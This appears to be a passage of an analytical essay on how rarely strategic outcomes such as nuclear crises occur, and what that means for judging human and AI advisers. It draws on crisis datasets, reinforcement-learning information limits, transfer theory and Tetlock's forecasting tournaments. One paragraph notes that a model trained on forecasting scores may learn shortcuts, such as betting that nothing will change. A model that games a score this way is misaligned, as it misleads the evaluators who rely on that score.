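Wars in general are more common than nuclear wars, but a long quiet period is still weaker evidence than it seems. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used the record from 1823 to 2003 to simulate histories in which the risk of war never changed. Most of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, which had five or fewer new large wars. The University of Colorado's summary of the research (2018) quotes him as saying that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Researchers also disagree about how to measure a war's size. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, use deaths per 100,000 of the world's population instead of total deaths because they want to know the risk to a random person.

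### How many crises there are

The standard list of international crises comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, which counts 512 from 1918 to 2021, or about five a year. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007) defines a crisis as a situation in which a state's leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. Most of the crises on the list did not involve two nuclear powers.

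The best-known dataset on crises between nuclear-armed states comes from Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal tends to win. The dataset has 52 observations, but *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) points out that each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side. A US victory over the Soviet Union, for example, would also be recorded as a Soviet defeat, which adds no evidence. That leaves 26 pairs, from only 20 crises between 1946 and 2001.

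The table compares these supplies with the numbers derived above, assuming that every case is independent and that the advisers forecast all of them. The rate for quick questions is an assumption about how many one forecaster might answer.

| Source of cases | Cases a year | Time to reach 165 | Time to reach 659 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty quick questions a week | 1,040 | 8 weeks | 33 weeks |
| All international crises | 4.9 | 34 years | 134 years |
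| Crises between nuclear-armed states | 0.36 | 462 years | 1,845 years |

Even twenty quick questions a week is slow by the standards of AI research. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that automatically wrote 1,499 questions and determined their answers. It annulled five, and 29.1% of the total resolved as yes. If the outcomes were independent, one batch of that size would be enough to detect an adviser who was off by about seven points.

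Crises are far from independent. The same rivals return with the same arsenals and sometimes the same leaders, so an adviser who misreads Moscow in one crisis is likely to misread it in the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each related group and ρ is the correlation between them. If, for illustration, the 512 crises fell into groups of eight with a correlation of 0.3, they would count as 512/3.1, or about 165, independent cases. A century of the world's crises would be just enough to detect that an adviser was off by twenty points.

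Grouping the observations correctly weakened Kroenig's result. Higgins and colleagues found that a faulty identifier in his data had sorted them into the wrong groups. His published analysis implied a 0.3% chance of seeing a pattern this strong if the size of the arsenal made no difference. Correcting the groups raised this to 3.9%, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to 7.2%, above the usual 5% limit.

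Higgins and colleagues also disputed which crises belonged in Kroenig's data. They would drop the Six Day War, because the CIA believed that Israel had no nuclear weapons yet, and a 1964 crisis in the Congo, because the United States did little more than assist a Belgian rescue mission. They also questioned how Kroenig had coded some outcomes. He had counted the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory based on Henry Kissinger's memoirs, although Chinese troops were allowed to stay on the disputed island. When Higgins and colleagues gave their whole set of corrections just a 5% chance of being right, Kroenig's finding was not statistically significant even at the looser 10% level. They found that states with an arsenal able to survive a first strike tended to do better, but they advised caution about that as well because "there simply is not enough data."

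Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counted different events from Kroenig and reached the opposite conclusion. They collected threats that nuclear states had made to force concessions and found that nuclear superiority did not consistently make those threats work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Governments also choose which confrontations to enter, so recorded crises are a poor guide to what would have happened in the crises they avoided. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that the states still in a crisis as it escalates tend to be similar in commitment and capability, because the others have already backed down.

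### What a single outcome can teach a model

Outcome-based training also depends on having enough outcomes, and the shortage can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with a fair coin toss. When one answer is more likely, learning the answer provides less information on average because it is seldom a surprise. An event with a 30% chance provides 0.88 bits on average, and one with a 1% chance provides 0.08. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, 81 years of history provide about 6.5 bits on average.

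Language models first learn by predicting text, and they receive a correction for every *token*, a word or part of a word. Outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning, gives much less feedback. The model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives one reward, as *bits per sample* explains. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to training software, the common algorithms get roughly one bit of information from each attempt. *sft v rl* (2025) reports an estimate by the AI researcher John Schulman that 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provide at most about 320,000 bits.

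Forecasting questions provide less than that. Each of the 32 attempts at a mathematics problem can be right or wrong independently of the others, so each can add a bit. But 32 forecasts of the Portuguese runoff share one result, so together they provide at most one bit about the world. The 5,120 questions used to train the *Future-as-Label* model therefore supplied at most 5,120 bits from real events, however many forecasts the model made.

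The reward also does not show which steps helped. Suppose a habit, such as asking early how the opponent could retreat without humiliation, raises the rate of successful settlements from 50% to 55%. Detecting this with the same 5% and 80% standards would take about 1,560 crises in which the adviser had the habit and as many without it. With quick tasks, a training algorithm can average over thousands of attempts to find the useful steps. The missile crisis ended peacefully because of a blockade, a secret trade of missiles and restraint aboard a submarine, but the single outcome doesn't show how much each mattered.

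Counting bits can be misleading, however, because reinforcement learning works much better than this arithmetic suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle, and one view it describes is that such training only brings out behaviour the model already has. If that is right, a few bits could still be valuable, because ten noise-free bits can select one of 1,024 candidate strategies. Strategic outcomes are noisy, since a good strategy can end badly, and selection helps only if one of the candidates is good. But a model with extensive prior knowledge of crises might need far fewer outcomes than a model with none.

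### Whether knowledge can replace outcomes

An evaluator also knows something before the first result comes in. One who already favors the 1% adviser by 4 to 1 needs only a further factor of 5 from the record to reach 20 to 1, which cuts the expected wait from 213 years to 114. If the evaluator had favored the wrong adviser by 4 to 1, the record would have to supply a factor of 80, and the wait would grow to about 312 years. Prior knowledge saves time only to the extent that it is correct, and the evaluator needs evidence other than the missing outcomes to check it.

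Theory might help by breaking a rare event into more common steps, but only if there is separate evidence about the intermediate steps. The yearly risk of nuclear war from crises is the number of crises a year multiplied by the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war. None of the 20 crises in Kroenig's data did, which puts the upper limit on that chance at about 14%. Multiplying by 0.36 crises a year gives an upper limit of 5% a year. Counting the 56 years without a nuclear war from 1946 to 2001 gives an upper limit of 5.2%, so breaking the risk into these two steps gains almost nothing. Useful separate evidence would include how often a crisis leads to shooting and how often shooting leads to a nuclear launch.

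Near misses cannot stand in for actual outcomes when we don't know how close they came. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. It doesn't estimate a probability, because that would require knowing how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree. According to one study it cites, many incidents came quite close, while according to another, none has since the Second World War. Even the story of Savitsky's torpedo is uncertain. Baum and colleagues note that in some accounts Arkhipov did help calm him down, but the submarine was never close to launching it.

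More detail about each crisis has a similar limit. In *Introducing the ICBe Dataset*, Douglass and colleagues (2022) extracted the sequence of events within each crisis from written narratives, so researchers can study how crises unfold as well as how they end. Such detail can correct specific errors, such as a false belief about who moved first, but it doesn't add any crises. Specialists can also know a case extremely well and still disagree about it.

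In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald argue that the United States had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first in 1962. Part of their evidence is a briefing in which Kennedy was told that some Soviet weapons would reach the United States even after an American first strike. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), Brendan Green and Austin Long cite the same briefing as evidence of American superiority, since the Soviet Union would have suffered far worse. They argue that scholars often resolve such ambiguities in favour of the theory they already hold. If so, the conclusions of a detailed case study partly reflect the assumptions the scholar started with.

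A good theory can increase the number of cases needed. Bell and Macdonald divide nuclear crises into four types by how strong the incentives to strike first are and how well leaders can control escalation. They use these types to explain why different studies have found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end. But if the types work differently, each needs its own evidence, and 20 crises provide only about five cases per type. Clauset was more hopeful about his own subject, telling *Nautilus* that a model with information about who fought, where and why might reduce the 100 to 140 years "to some degree".

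Knowledge of this kind is most useful for rejecting bad advisers. It lets a government dismiss one who gets the geography wrong or forgets that the other side can retaliate, without waiting for a run of crises. Outcomes can also expose very large errors quickly. For events with a 30% chance, 20 independent cases are enough to catch an adviser who is off by 57 points. It is harder to choose between two competent advisers who differ by ten points on a question where ten points could decide whether a government goes to war. Replays of a simulated crisis can supply hundreds of extra results, but these are only as informative as the simulation is accurate. The other obvious reason to trust one adviser more is a long record of short-range forecasts, which counts towards the 4 to 1 only to the extent that the skill behind it transfers to strategic advice.

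## What must hold for skill on quick tasks to carry over

A forecasting record is evidence only of the skills that forecasting uses. An adviser during the Cuban missile crisis had to estimate how likely the Soviets were to fight, work out what each response would change, think of responses nobody had proposed, and decide how much risk was worth taking. Answering questions about next month's elections uses only some of those skills.

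### The parts of a strategic judgment

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, sorts strategic questions into four levels, extending the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The first level covers what will happen if present trends continue, the second covers what a familiar action will do, and the third covers what would happen under an action the organisation has never tried. Questions at the fourth level require a new explanation of how a desired result could come about. The essay illustrates the difference between the first two levels with a delivery company whose customers buy more when they have discount coupons. The company can forecast sales from that correlation, but to decide how many coupons to send, it must also know how many of those customers would have bought anyway.

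The question about Ventura's chances in the Portuguese runoff belongs on the lowest level because nobody who answered it had to choose an action. A *conditional question* asks how likely one event is if another occurs, such as "If the government imposes sanctions, will there be a ceasefire by June?" This looks closer to strategy, but an evaluator can score it only if the government imposes sanctions. Governments also tend to impose them in the worst disputes, so the answer reflects both the effect of sanctions and the reasons for imposing them. A *causal question* asks what sanctions would change compared with not imposing them, and a single outcome can't answer it.

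The table divides strategic judgment into six parts and marks which of them short-range forecasting questions exercise.

| Part | Example from October 1962 | Exercised by quick forecasting questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating probabilities | Will Soviet ships challenge a blockade? | Yes, over short horizons |
| Estimating what an action changes | How much likelier is war after a strike than after a blockade? | Rarely |
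| Inventing options | Could a secret trade of missiles end the crisis? | No, someone else writes the question |
| Weighing aims | How much risk of war is it worth running to remove the missiles? | No |
| Anticipating an opponent | How would Khrushchev answer a strike? | Partly, but the opponent never reacts to the forecaster |
| Timing | Strike before the Soviets camouflage the missiles, or wait? | Partly, since deadlines call for an estimate of when, but not a choice of when to act |

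Other quick tasks cover some of the missing skills. Chess players practice timing and anticipating an opponent, and every game has a clear result, but the rules fix both the options and the aim. Better probabilities improve any decision once the options and aims are settled, but they do not help an adviser notice a plan that no one has considered.

The same essay predicts that AI will enter strategy "where its performance is most measurable" rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If so, a foreign ministry could come to trust an AI system for its scores on the first row of the table and then let it influence the other five.

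### How much worse a model can do on a new task

For predictions, learning theory gives a precise answer to how much performance can drop. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a system that learns from one kind of case and then has to work on another, such as a spam filter trained on many people's email and given to a new user. The system answers yes or no, and its error is the share of cases it gets wrong. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, they proved that for any model *h*

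error on the new task ≤ error on the old task + ½d + λ

The error on the old task is easy to measure, since the old task has plenty of known answers.

The term ½d measures how different the old and new cases look. Two models that the training could have produced may disagree more often on one set of cases than on the other. The largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs of models, is ½d. Estimating it requires the cases but not the answers. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and treat the cases as similar if it does little better than guessing. An evaluator could run that comparison today on a thousand election questions and a thousand descriptions of crises.

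The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on the old and new tasks together, that any single model of the kind in use could reach. If λ is large, no such model does both tasks well, so a good score on the old task is weak evidence of skill on the new one. But an evaluator can't calculate λ without outcomes from the new task, which are needed to measure how often models are wrong there. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that some model performs well on both tasks, but that assumption is in doubt for strategic decisions.

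An invented example shows that λ can be large even when the other two terms are small. A model reads a description of a government and predicts whether it will fall. In the old task the horizon is three months, and 5% of governments fall. In the new task it is ten years, and 70% do. The descriptions are the same in both tasks, so ½d is zero, and suppose they contain no clue about which governments will survive. A model that always answers "no" is wrong 5% of the time on the old task and 70% of the time on the new one, and the three-month results give no sign of the higher error. No other model has a lower total error across the two tasks, so λ is 0.05 + 0.70, or 0.75. The bound therefore allows an error on the new task of up to 0.05 + 0 + 0.75, or 80%.

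Telling the model which horizon applies would let it answer "no" for three months and "yes" for ten years, which lowers λ to 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. But the three-month and ten-year cases would then differ, so two flexible models could agree on every three-month question and disagree on every ten-year one, which makes ½d equal to 1. The upper bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, though the skill might still carry over. Large language models are certainly flexible enough for this to happen. The bound also covers only yes-or-no predictions, and so at best the first row of the table.

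Ben-David and colleagues are more encouraging about the value of a few outcomes from the new task. They train a model to minimise a weighted average of its errors on the old and new tasks. Giving the new cases more weight reduces the effect of differences between the tasks but makes the result noisier, because there are few new cases. When they tested this on classifying opinions in text as positive or negative, intermediate weights did better than using only the old cases, using only the new ones or weighting every case equally. A few dozen scored strategic decisions might therefore improve a model trained on thousands of quick questions, but the evaluator would need to test it on other decisions.

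### When early results can stand in for late ones

An evaluator could score strategic decisions by their early results instead of relying on a different task. Economists have studied such *proxy outcomes* closely because they face long delays too. A job training programme may take nine years to show its full effect on employment. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out a method for estimating that effect sooner. They use past records to work out how early results, such as employment in the first few quarters, predict the late result. They then run an experiment to measure the programme's effect on the early results, and convert that into a predicted long-term effect.

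The method requires a fair comparison between people who did and did not receive the programme, as in a randomised trial. It also makes two stronger assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the programme affects the late result only through the early results the researchers measured. *Comparability* means that the link between early and late results is the same in the experiment as in the past records.

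Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme with four sites. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and, for the other three sites, the record of who had received training. Using six quarters of early data, they closely predicted the programme's long-term effect at Riverside, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. They could check the prediction only because the nine-year results were already available. They prove that without long-term results, the assumptions jointly have "no testable implications", meaning that no pattern in the available data could contradict them.

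Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mediator proposes a ceasefire deal for a border dispute. The early measure is whether the border is calm after six months, and the late one is whether war breaks out within ten years. In past disputes without such a deal, half were calm at six months. War followed in 10% of the calm disputes and 40% of the others, so the overall risk of war was 25%. The deal raises the chance of calm at six months to 80%, but it also lets both armies rearm.

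| | Calm at six months | War if calm | War if not calm | Overall risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past disputes, no deal | 50% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Predicted with the deal | 80% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Actual with the deal | 80% | 30% | 50% | 34% |

Based on the early results, we would expect the deal to cut the risk of war by nine points, but it actually raises the risk by nine. The early results fail as a surrogate for the risk of war because rearmament affects that risk without disturbing the calm.

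The same figures could also have arisen if the deal caused no rearmament but border disputes everywhere had become more dangerous since the old records were made. Comparability would then have failed. Without the deal, the risk would now be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%, and the deal would have cut it to 34%. The early data and the final result are the same in both cases, but the deal was a mistake in the first case and a success in the second. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator would need the ten-year results of recent disputes that had no deal.

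Doctors, for example, used to prescribe drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, on the reasonable theory that irregular heartbeats lead to sudden death. In the CAST trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The NIH describes the trial as an early example of relying too much on such substitute measures, but adds that they sometimes work. Many drugs that lower blood pressure do reduce strokes.

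Athey and colleagues recommend measuring several early results at once. Clicks on an advertisement predict sales well until someone writes clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would remove some of the error. In the border dispute, a count of arms purchases would have revealed the rearmament, but only an evaluator who had thought of that danger would have known to count them. Athey and colleagues also want researchers to build a library of early measures that have matched long-term results across many programmes. There may be enough job training programmes to do this, but there will not be enough crises between nuclear powers.

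### Short problems and long chains of reasoning

Strategic advice also involves long chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied whether practice on short problems prepares a language model for long ones. They use "horizon" to mean the number of linked steps, not the time until a result is known. They linked school arithmetic problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next, and rewarded the model only if the final answer was right. In one chain, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter.

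If mistakes at each step were independent, a model that solves single problems with probability *p* would solve a chain of *h* problems with probability *p* multiplied by itself *h* times. The small model they used solved 82.8% of single problems, which implies 68.5% for chains of two and 56.8% for chains of three. It actually managed 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore added a second factor, σ, for skills that only longer chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate values. If *s*ⱼ is the chance that everything is still correct after step *j*, then

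sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Their formal argument assumes, but does not prove, that training on chains shorter than *j* can raise *p* but cannot change σⱼ, the long-chain skill. They do derive that a model trained only on long chains succeeds so rarely that the number of attempts it needs for a useful adjustment grows exponentially with chain length. If training starts with short chains and gradually lengthens them, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

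Their experiments compared these approaches. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Five-step chains only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Gradually lengthened, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

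Practice on single problems made the model better at them but barely helped with chains of four or five. The assumption about σ also looks roughly right at the third step. Dividing the score on three-step chains by the score on two-step chains estimates how often the model gets the third step right after getting the first two right. This estimate was 57% before training and 51% after training on chains of up to two steps. It rose to 67% once the training included three-step chains. The same calculation for the fourth and fifth steps shows much smaller gains.

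Training on the lengthened chains also helped with some different kinds of problems. The model's score rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on a logic test and from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Ordinary training on single problems cut the logic score to 12.4%. Geometry got slightly worse even with the longer chains, falling from 3.7% to 2.6%. Skill carried over unevenly, and the designers could hardly have predicted the pattern without testing each task.

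For strategic advice, this suggests that thousands of quick forecasts could improve a model's individual estimates without improving its ability to combine them into a plan. Building longer problems out of short ones worked for arithmetic because every chain had a correct final answer, but a chain of moves and countermoves between governments has none. Adding years to a forecast also differs from adding steps to a calculation, because new leaders and weapons can appear in the meantime.

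### Can past data teach strategy at all?

Some management scholars think that AI systems lack a skill that practice on past data cannot teach. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that strategy often depends on beliefs that go beyond the evidence or even contradict it. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly because no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could. Lord Kelvin, president of the Royal Society, also thought flying machines impossible. In 1903, after the scientist Samuel Langley's public attempts failed, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

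Anyone who had weighed the available evidence would have sided with LeConte. Felin and Holweg argue that progress came from people who used a theory of how flight could work to choose experiments, which then produced the missing data. They think AI systems cannot do this because the systems' beliefs only ever match the data they were given. McBride (2026) suggests a mechanism in *Mean Articulation Machines*. Language models favour continuations that resemble common patterns in their training text, so they tend to suppress the unusual ideas from which breakthroughs come. If this is right, they will be worse at inventing options and at estimating the effects of actions nobody has tried, two skills in the table that quick forecasting barely exercises.

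Felin returned to the argument in a published debate, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), citing a study of venture capital investors who had adopted machine learning tools. The investors became better at predicting outcomes that followed past patterns, but less likely to back the unusual companies that went on to rare, very large successes. This is his most relevant evidence, because prediction improved while judgment about exceptional cases got worse. However, the study concerns investors using particular tools, which may simply have been built to find companies like earlier winners.

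The flight example is weaker than it looks. Felin and Holweg admit they picked it "opportunistically", and a fair test would also count the people who defied the evidence and were wrong. In the same debate, Karim Lakhani of Harvard pointed out that the Wrights built on thirty years of earlier aviation research. Felipe Csaszar added that people, too, learn only from the past. He thinks AI systems could find new strategies by generating and testing far more combinations than a human team could.

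The broader claim that AI cannot solve new problems has turned out to be false. Communications of the ACM's *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column that makes much the same case as Felin and Holweg, relied partly on AI systems doing worse than people on ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the systems' training data. Later systems do much better on both the original puzzles and a harder version. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

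A computer can check a mathematical proof within minutes, so a system can try many strange ideas and keep the ones that work. Strategy lacks this advantage, because nobody can check an idea about ending a crisis in that way. Csaszar largely accepts this. He says AI can do strategy, provided that scholars make strategy "verifiable", and he proposes benchmarks such as forecasting how share prices will react to a company's announcements. Those are quick tasks, so their value also depends on whether skill at them carries over to strategy. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who took part in the debate, doubts that anyone knows what the correct answers for the biggest decisions would look like.

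### General ability and the lesson of chess

The optimistic view is that forecasting and strategy both draw on a general ability to reason, so a system that gets much better at one will improve at the other. The gains in logic from chained arithmetic give this some support. Csaszar also cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above those entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. But the investors judged how promising the plans looked, and nobody knows how the businesses would have done.

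Research on people gives reason for caution. Psychologists call learning that carries over to a very different task *far transfer*, and they often test for it with chess because the game seems to train planning and foresight in general. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master far outperformed weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Much of the master's skill was knowledge of chess positions, which does not help with military strategy.

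Teaching chess has had similarly modest effects on other skills. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed 24 studies of chess lessons and found moderate average gains in school subjects and mental skills. Few of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the gains may have come from novelty or extra attention. *Chess in Schools* (2016), by John Jerrim and colleagues, reported a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools in which pupils taught chess did no better at mathematics a year later.

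A language model learns from a much wider range of material than a schoolchild taking a weekly chess lesson, including histories of many crises, so less of what it needs may be far from what it has practised. Training on quick tasks might then teach it to make careful use of knowledge it already has. The human results do not rule this out, but they make it unwise to assume that a skill is general because it looks general.

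A forecasting record can also be informative without any far transfer. The chess trials tested whether practice at one task improves performance on another. A government choosing between advisers needs only a correlation between forecasting well and giving good strategic advice, whatever the cause. Mental abilities tend to be correlated. Strong chess players could be better than average at mathematics even if chess lessons teach no mathematics. Similarly, a government could use forecasting records to pick out good advisers even if forecasting taught them nothing about strategy.

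That argument weakens once developers train a system on the forecasting score. Training can raise the score without improving general ability, by teaching habits that work only on short-range questions, such as betting that little will change before the deadline. A correlation found among people who never trained for the test may therefore not hold for a model trained on thousands of similar questions.

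## Human forecasters on short-range and long-range questions

People who forecast politics well over a year or two also tend to do better than their peers over three to five years. The evidence comes from Expert Political Judgment, a series of small forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran from 1984 to 2003. Nobody has shown the same for forecasts made decades ahead, because very few of them have both a stated probability and a known result.

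### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock recounts in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the 284 participants, who included officials, professors and journalists, made 28,000 predictions. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same over the next two or five years. Each expert judged four countries, two inside their specialty and two outside it.

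The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple rules that extended the existing trend. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. Those who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on several, especially on long-term questions within their own specialty.

Tetlock later wrote that accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years. Luke Muehlhauser re-examined the published scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and found a smaller drop than he had expected. The experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on short-term questions and 16 on long-term ones. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over the short term and 13% over the long term. Accuracy was poor at both horizons and only slightly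 worse at the longer one. However, "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. Kahneman and Klein relied on these results when they called long-term political forecasting impossible, but the results hardly cover ten-year forecasts and do not cover twenty-five-year ones.

### How stable individual skill is

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects measurements of how consistently individuals perform. In Expert Political Judgment, the correlation between a person's calibration on short-term and long-term questions was 0.53. The correlation was 0.44 for the ability to separate what would happen from what would not. The correlations between performance inside and outside a person's specialty were lower, at 0.39 and 0.31.

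Suppose that a government has two randomly chosen forecasters and hires the one with the better short-term record. If scores follow bell curves with correlation *r*, the chance that this person is also better at long-term questions is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

The chance of hiring the right person is about 68% for a correlation of 0.53 and 65% for one of 0.44. Choosing by short-term record is therefore better than a coin toss, but the government would still hire the wrong person about a third of the time. These figures may also overstate how well the method works, because the short-term and long-term questions concerned the same countries, and knowing a country well would have helped with both. Calibration also depends on how willing someone is to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, and that habit can persist without any foresight.

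In 2011, the American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a much larger tournament. Over four years, tens of thousands of people made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions, such as whether Venezuela's head of state would resign by a given date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Most of its forecasts were about events one to six months ahead.

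Each year, the project named its best performers superforecasters. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's *Superforecasting*. If their first-year scores had been luck, nearly all would have lost it. But the project also put them into elite teams, according to Mellers, Stone and colleagues' *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). Working in those teams may have helped keep their scores high.

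Skill was also fairly stable among the project's forecasters in general. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.75 between people's accuracy on two random halves of the questions they answered. The correlation between rankings in one season and the next was only 0.37 or 0.44. Some of that difference may reflect real changes from year to year, though the two calculations used different scores and samples. Identifying good short-range forecasters has since become much quicker. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

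The project's results at its longest horizons were encouraging. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from one of its reports that plots accuracy against the time left before a question closed. At about 375 days, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline at longer horizons, but the chart covers only about a year, so it cannot show how accurate forecasts are ten years out.

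It seems that good forecasters also tend to excel at other quantitative and logical problems. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) as evidence for this. It fits the optimistic view that forecasting draws on a general ability to reason.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Expert Political Judgment had a small side project on longer-range forecasts, which could not be fully scored until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if it was backed by a verifiable test explosion. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for a slightly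 different list of 21, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of those from 1997 counted as experts on nuclear weapons, based on their own accounts of their careers and publications. Nine of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on borders and secession. Everyone worked fast, at about one country a minute on the nuclear questions, and had to choose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of their answers were zero.

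The table gives average Brier scores, with two simple rules for comparison. One always predicts no change, and the other always predicts the actual base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | | |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
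| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | | |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |

The nuclear experts clearly beat the non-experts and, at 10 and 25 years, both simple rules. When they put a country's chance of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so their advantage did not come from predicting proliferation everywhere. The border experts did no better than non-experts, although both groups beat the simple rules.

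Another way to score the forecasts is by how often forecasters gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that did not. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that this figure fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at twenty-five for the nuclear experts, and from 93% to 89% for the non-experts. On borders it fell from 86% to 75%.

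One forecaster's explanation from 1997 suggests what the experts knew. The forecaster judged that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The same forecaster thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

The nuclear experts were also better at calculating how risk accumulates over time. If a country has a constant 10% chance of declaring in any five-year period, the chance is 19% over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over twenty-five. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates too little to match a constant risk, and the nuclear experts came closest to matching it.

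### How few events carry the result

Only three countries on the nuclear lists made the change: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan's tests followed India's, so the three changes were not fully independent. Because the forecasters judged Pakistan and North Korea in both years, the three changes account for five of the 42 questions at the 25-year horizon and 10 of the 126 scores over all three horizons.

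The published averages make it possible to estimate how much of the experts' advantage came from those ten. If a group's forecasts for an event have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, its average Brier score on that event is

(m − y)² + s²

For the countries that declared within 25 years, the experts' forecasts averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so their mean squared error was 0.28² + 0.25² ≈ 0.14. The non-experts' forecasts averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so their mean squared error was about 0.29. The same calculation for every horizon, and for the countries that did not declare, shows that the 10 scores supplied nearly 60% of the experts' total advantage. The rest came from the lower probabilities that experts gave to countries such as Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan, which never declared.

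Some of the more impressive statistics rest on even less evidence. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues say that a government acting whenever the experts' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation. But only one country, Pakistan in the 1997 exercise, declared that it had nuclear weapons within five years of a forecast. Eleven experts judged Pakistan, so the 82% means that nine of them gave it a probability of at least 30%.

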